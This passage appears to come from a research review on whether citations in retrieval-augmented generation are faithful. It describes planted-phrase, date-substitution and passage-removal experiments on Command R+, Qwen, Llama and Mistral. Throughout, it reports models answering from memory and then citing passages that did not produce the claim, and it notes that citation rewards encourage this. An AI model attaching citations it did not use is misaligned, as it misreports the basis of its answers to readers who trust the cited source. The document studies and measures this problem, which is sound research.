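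The model cited the altered document in 12% of cases when it came from an unrelated question, 55% when the model had cited it for something else, and 57% when the model had judged it relevant but had not cited it. The 57% is how often a planted phrase attracted a citation under the most favourable of the three conditions, so it doesn't measure how many citations in ordinary answers are unfaithful. It is the source of the widely repeated claim that up to 57% of citations lack faithfulness. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026), for example, presents it as a finding about citations in current systems.

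Some of the altered documents may also have supported the claim. A passage about the *Rocky* films that ends in "Carl Weathers" is close to a statement that he was in them. The published version, *Correctness is not Faithfulness in Retrieval Augmented Generation Attributions* (2025), checks for this by giving the model only the altered document. The model reproduced the phrase in 14% to 21% of cases, compared with roughly 30% to 40% when it had documents it had originally cited. Most of the altered documents therefore probably didn't contain the claim, but the check doesn't rule it out for all of them.

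Command R+ is also an odd choice for testing generation-time citation, because it already has a complete draft when it cites. Cohere's prompt has it write the answer without citations first and then write it again with them.

Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, repeated the experiment on Qwen2.5-7B, which wrote its answer and citations in one pass, with one citation per sentence. Asked who plays the Joker in *The Dark Knight*, the model cited an article on Heath Ledger. Khan and Bhuyan then added "Heath Ledger plays the" to the plot summary of an unrelated Batman episode. The model gave the same answer but cited the plot summary, although the Ledger article was still in its input.

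The citation moved to the altered passage for 14.0% of claims on Natural Questions, 9.1% and 14.8% on two other datasets based on Wikipedia, and 2.9% on a dataset of web text. These figures include answers in which the planted words didn't reappear. Including such answers for Command R+ would lower its figure from 57% to 39%. The citation format may account for some of the remaining gap, since Command R+ could add a document to its list while Qwen had to give up its original choice.

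Khan and Bhuyan acknowledge that citing the edited passage could count as following instructions, because the passage now contains the words and the prompt tells the model to answer from the passages. Either way, the test shows that matching words can decide which document gets the marker. It doesn't show that the answer came from memory, because Qwen could have read the Ledger article and then written the wrong number.

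### Replacing a fact in the passages

Abbas and colleagues used the first sign in their experiment with altered dates and other numbers. They counted an answer as coming from memory if it kept the original value, and they discarded the 19% to 24% of cases in which the answer gave neither the original value nor the false one.

One question was when the Seljuk Empire began and ended. The edited passages gave 1866, but Qwen2.5-7B wrote that the empire began in 1037 and cited two of those passages. In another case, the same model's citation was faithful even though its answer was absurd. It wrote that Apple released the first iPhone in 1967, the date given in its edited passages.

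| Model | Claims from memory (%) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 1.2 | 0.6 to 2.6 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 6.5 | 4.5 to 9.3 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 8.3 | 6.1 to 11.2 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 8.2 | 6.0 to 11.2 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 13.3 | 10.4 to 16.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 15.7 | 12.6 to 19.4 |

Larger Qwen models answered from memory more often, but Llama did so about twice as often as the Qwen model closest to it in size. The four larger models still added citations to 89% to 100% of these claims, although the passages no longer contained the values.

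The percentages depend heavily on the details of the test. At first, the researchers edited the text of each passage but not its title. A passage titled "2016 Summer Olympics" might then say 2029 in its text, and a model that took 2016 from the title appeared to be answering from memory. Between 31% and 95% of the supposed memory cases had the original value in a title or in the question. The researchers then edited the titles too and dropped cases in which the question contained the original value. The rate fell from 18.7% to 8.2% for Qwen 7B and from 22.3% to 15.7% for Llama.

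The size of the change matters too:

| Change to the date | Qwen 7B, from memory (%) | Qwen 14B, from memory (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 5 years | 4.6 | 8.5 |
| 18 to 40 years (the default) | 8.2 | 13.3 |
| 120 to 200 years | 16.3 | 17.6 |

A model that rejects a date that is off by two centuries is arguably behaving well. Abbas and colleagues accept this and say their test measures "resistance to contradicting evidence". The smallest change is the best guide to ordinary use because it gives the model the least reason to distrust the passage.

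The 14-billion-parameter model sometimes flagged the edits as possible errors. When asked for the year the last season of *Jersey Shore* aired, it gave the false year, 2029, with citations, but added that the dates seemed unusually high and might be a mistake in the sources. It added such caveats in about a quarter of its cases. The researchers counted those answers as coming from the passages, and excluding them would raise the model's rate from 13.3% to 20.0%.

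### When memory and the source agree

Every edited passage conflicts with the model's memory, whereas in ordinary use the source and the memory usually agree. Qwen 7B could give the right value for 220 of 425 claims without any documents. When the edited passages contradicted those values, the model followed the passages for 191 of the 220 claims.

Whether those 191 claims count as coming from the documents depends on the test. Editing the passages changed the answer, so the documents evidently had an influence, but removing them would have made no difference because the model could have answered without them. About 8% of this model's claims were independent of its sources by the substitution test, while the figure would be about 52% by a removal test. Defining the source of a claim by causal effect doesn't settle the matter when either the document or the model's existing knowledge would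 have been enough to produce the claim.

This also makes unfaithful citations hard to detect. Abbas and colleagues compared ten ways to tell whether a claim came from the model's memory or from the passages. The best methods compared the model's probabilities for the disputed value with and without the documents. On average, these ranked a random claim from memory as more suspicious than a random claim from the passages about 79% of the time. Methods that remove passages, including a version of SelfCite's test, did so 59% to 67% of the time. Even with the best method, no more than 45% of the flagged claims came from memory, so most warning labels would be wrong. The method mostly detects whether the model could have answered without the documents, which doesn't show that it did.

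### Why entailment checks miss the problem

Entailment models did about as well as chance at spotting claims from memory. Abbas and colleagues tested four of them on the output of all six language models. On average, the entailment models gave a claim from memory a lower support score than a claim from the passages 53% of the time, where guessing would give 50%.

The researchers' explanation is that a model answering from memory cites a passage that agrees with its answer, so a support check finds no problem. This is true of ordinary answers and hardly needs an experiment to show it. If the passage and the answer both give Berlin, the passage supports the claim whether the model took it from the passage or from memory.

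But it can't explain this result, because the entailment models read the edited passages, which contradicted the claims made from memory. For Qwen 7B, the cited passage contained the claimed value in none of the 35 memory cases and in 96.5% of the others, so comparing the dates would have separated the two groups almost perfectly. The entailment models failed because they overlooked a changed number. A better checker would do well on the edited passages but still couldn't spot post-rationalization in ordinary answers.

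### Removing the cited passage

A third test removes the cited passage and checks whether the marker disappears. Pandya (2026), in *Progressive Training for Explainable Citation-Grounded Dialogue*, applied it to six small models trained to converse in English and Hindi, citing sources with phrases such as "According to [1]". Three were encoder-decoder models, which have a separate component for reading the input, and three were decoder-only models, which handle input and output as one sequence, as most current chatbots do. The table shows the percentage of markers that disappeared when the cited passage was removed.

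| Model | Type | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flan-T5-Base | Encoder-decoder | 65 | 89 |
| Flan-T5-Large | Encoder-decoder | 66 | 91 |
| Flan-T5-XL | Encoder-decoder | 96 | 81 |
| LLaMA-3.2-1B | Decoder-only | 70 | 63 |
| Gemma-2-2B | Decoder-only | 73 | 0 |
| Mistral-7B | Decoder-only | 77 | 0 |

After training, Mistral had a citation F1 of 0.77 on the full test set, yet none of its citation markers depended on the passage being there. Pandya concludes that decoder-only models learn the form of a citation without grounding it in the source.

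The evidence for this general claim is thin. Gemma had stopped citing on the 100 examples used for this test, so it had no markers that could disappear. LLaMA is also decoder-only, and most of its markers did disappear. The conclusion therefore rests mainly on Mistral.

The training task may be part of the reason. Five of the six models finished with nearly the same citation F1 in English, 0.98, and Flan-T5-Base had scored 0.96 before any training, when its answers barely resembled the reference answers. These scores suggest that a fixed rule, such as always citing passage 1, would have worked nearly as well as reading the passages. If so, training would have done little to teach Mistral anything more.

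The test is also more conclusive when the marker stays after its passage is removed, because this shows that the citation didn't depend on the passage. If the marker disappears, the citation depended on the passage, but the model could still have produced the claim from memory.

### Who needs faithfulness as well as support

Many readers only need a citation to support the claim. Someone who opens a source to confirm that Berlin is the capital of Germany needs the page to say so, whether or not the model read it. A reliable passage is evidence for what it says however the model reached its answer, so Abbas and colleagues seem to go too far when they argue that a passage has no confirmatory power if it didn't produce the claim. The real risk for this reader is that a model that starts from a remembered answer may cite the one passage that agrees and ignore three that don't.

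Faithfulness matters more when the reader can't easily check the source. Wallat and colleagues give law and medicine as examples, because the documents are complex and a reader may accept an answer because its source is reputable. If the model answered a question about drug interactions from memory and then cited a respected journal, the reader would be trusting the answer because of a journal the model didn't use to produce it.

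Some uses of citations require the cited source to have determined the answer. *The Deterministic Horizon* describes an assistant that decides whether something complies with regulations and cites a particular paragraph. By the paper's standard, the citation is valid only if removing that paragraph would change the decision. This test is demanding because a model that had memorised a well-known rule could fail it even after reading the paragraph carefully.

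Organisations similarly need an assistant's answers to change when their documents do, for example when a company cuts its refund period from 30 days to 14. The Seljuk answer stayed the same when its sources changed, and its citations made it look current.

### Why citing more doesn't help

Suppose a model makes 100 claims, 84 from its passages and 16 from memory, which is close to Llama's rate, and the passages happen to support all 100. If the model cites every claim, its citation rate, precision and recall are all 100%, but 16 of its citations misstate where the claim came from. If it cites a random half, about 8 of its 50 citations do, which is still 16%. That share would fall only if the model cited claims from memory less often than claims from the passages, and the larger models in Abbas and colleagues' study cited both about equally often.

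Encouraging a model to cite may even raise the share of claims it makes from memory. When the researchers added worked examples of cited answers to Qwen 7B's prompt, that share rose from 5.4% with no examples to 12.6% with four. They suggest that a model that cites more readily makes more citable claims that it could get wrong.

Wallat and colleagues propose that a model should leave claims it makes from memory uncited, or name "model memory" as the source. In the example above, this would make every remaining citation faithful but lower citation recall from 100% to 84%. Existing rewards discourage this. The fine-grained rewards that Huang, Hu and colleagues used add points for a supporting citation and subtract points for a missing one, regardless of where the claim came from, so this kind of training teaches a model to attach citations to claims it makes from memory.

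Rewarding correct answers doesn't seem to help either. Khan and Bhuyan ran their test on three search agents that other groups had trained from Qwen2.5-7B by reinforcement learning, with rewards based mainly on the final answer. None was measurably more faithful than the original model, and one was slightly worse on one dataset. The study could reliably detect only differences of about 7 percentage points or more, so a smaller improvement is possible.

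Khan and Bhuyan suggest making the planting test part of training, with a penalty whenever a citation follows the planted words, but they haven't tried it. The closest evidence that this could work is in *Beyond Correctness*. Xu, Wu and colleagues (2025) rewarded a search agent for reasoning that drew on the text it had retrieved. As judged by a model, its reasoning did so about 14% more often than a comparable agent's. They measured the agent's reasoning, not its citation markers, so it's unclear whether the same approach would make citations more faithful.
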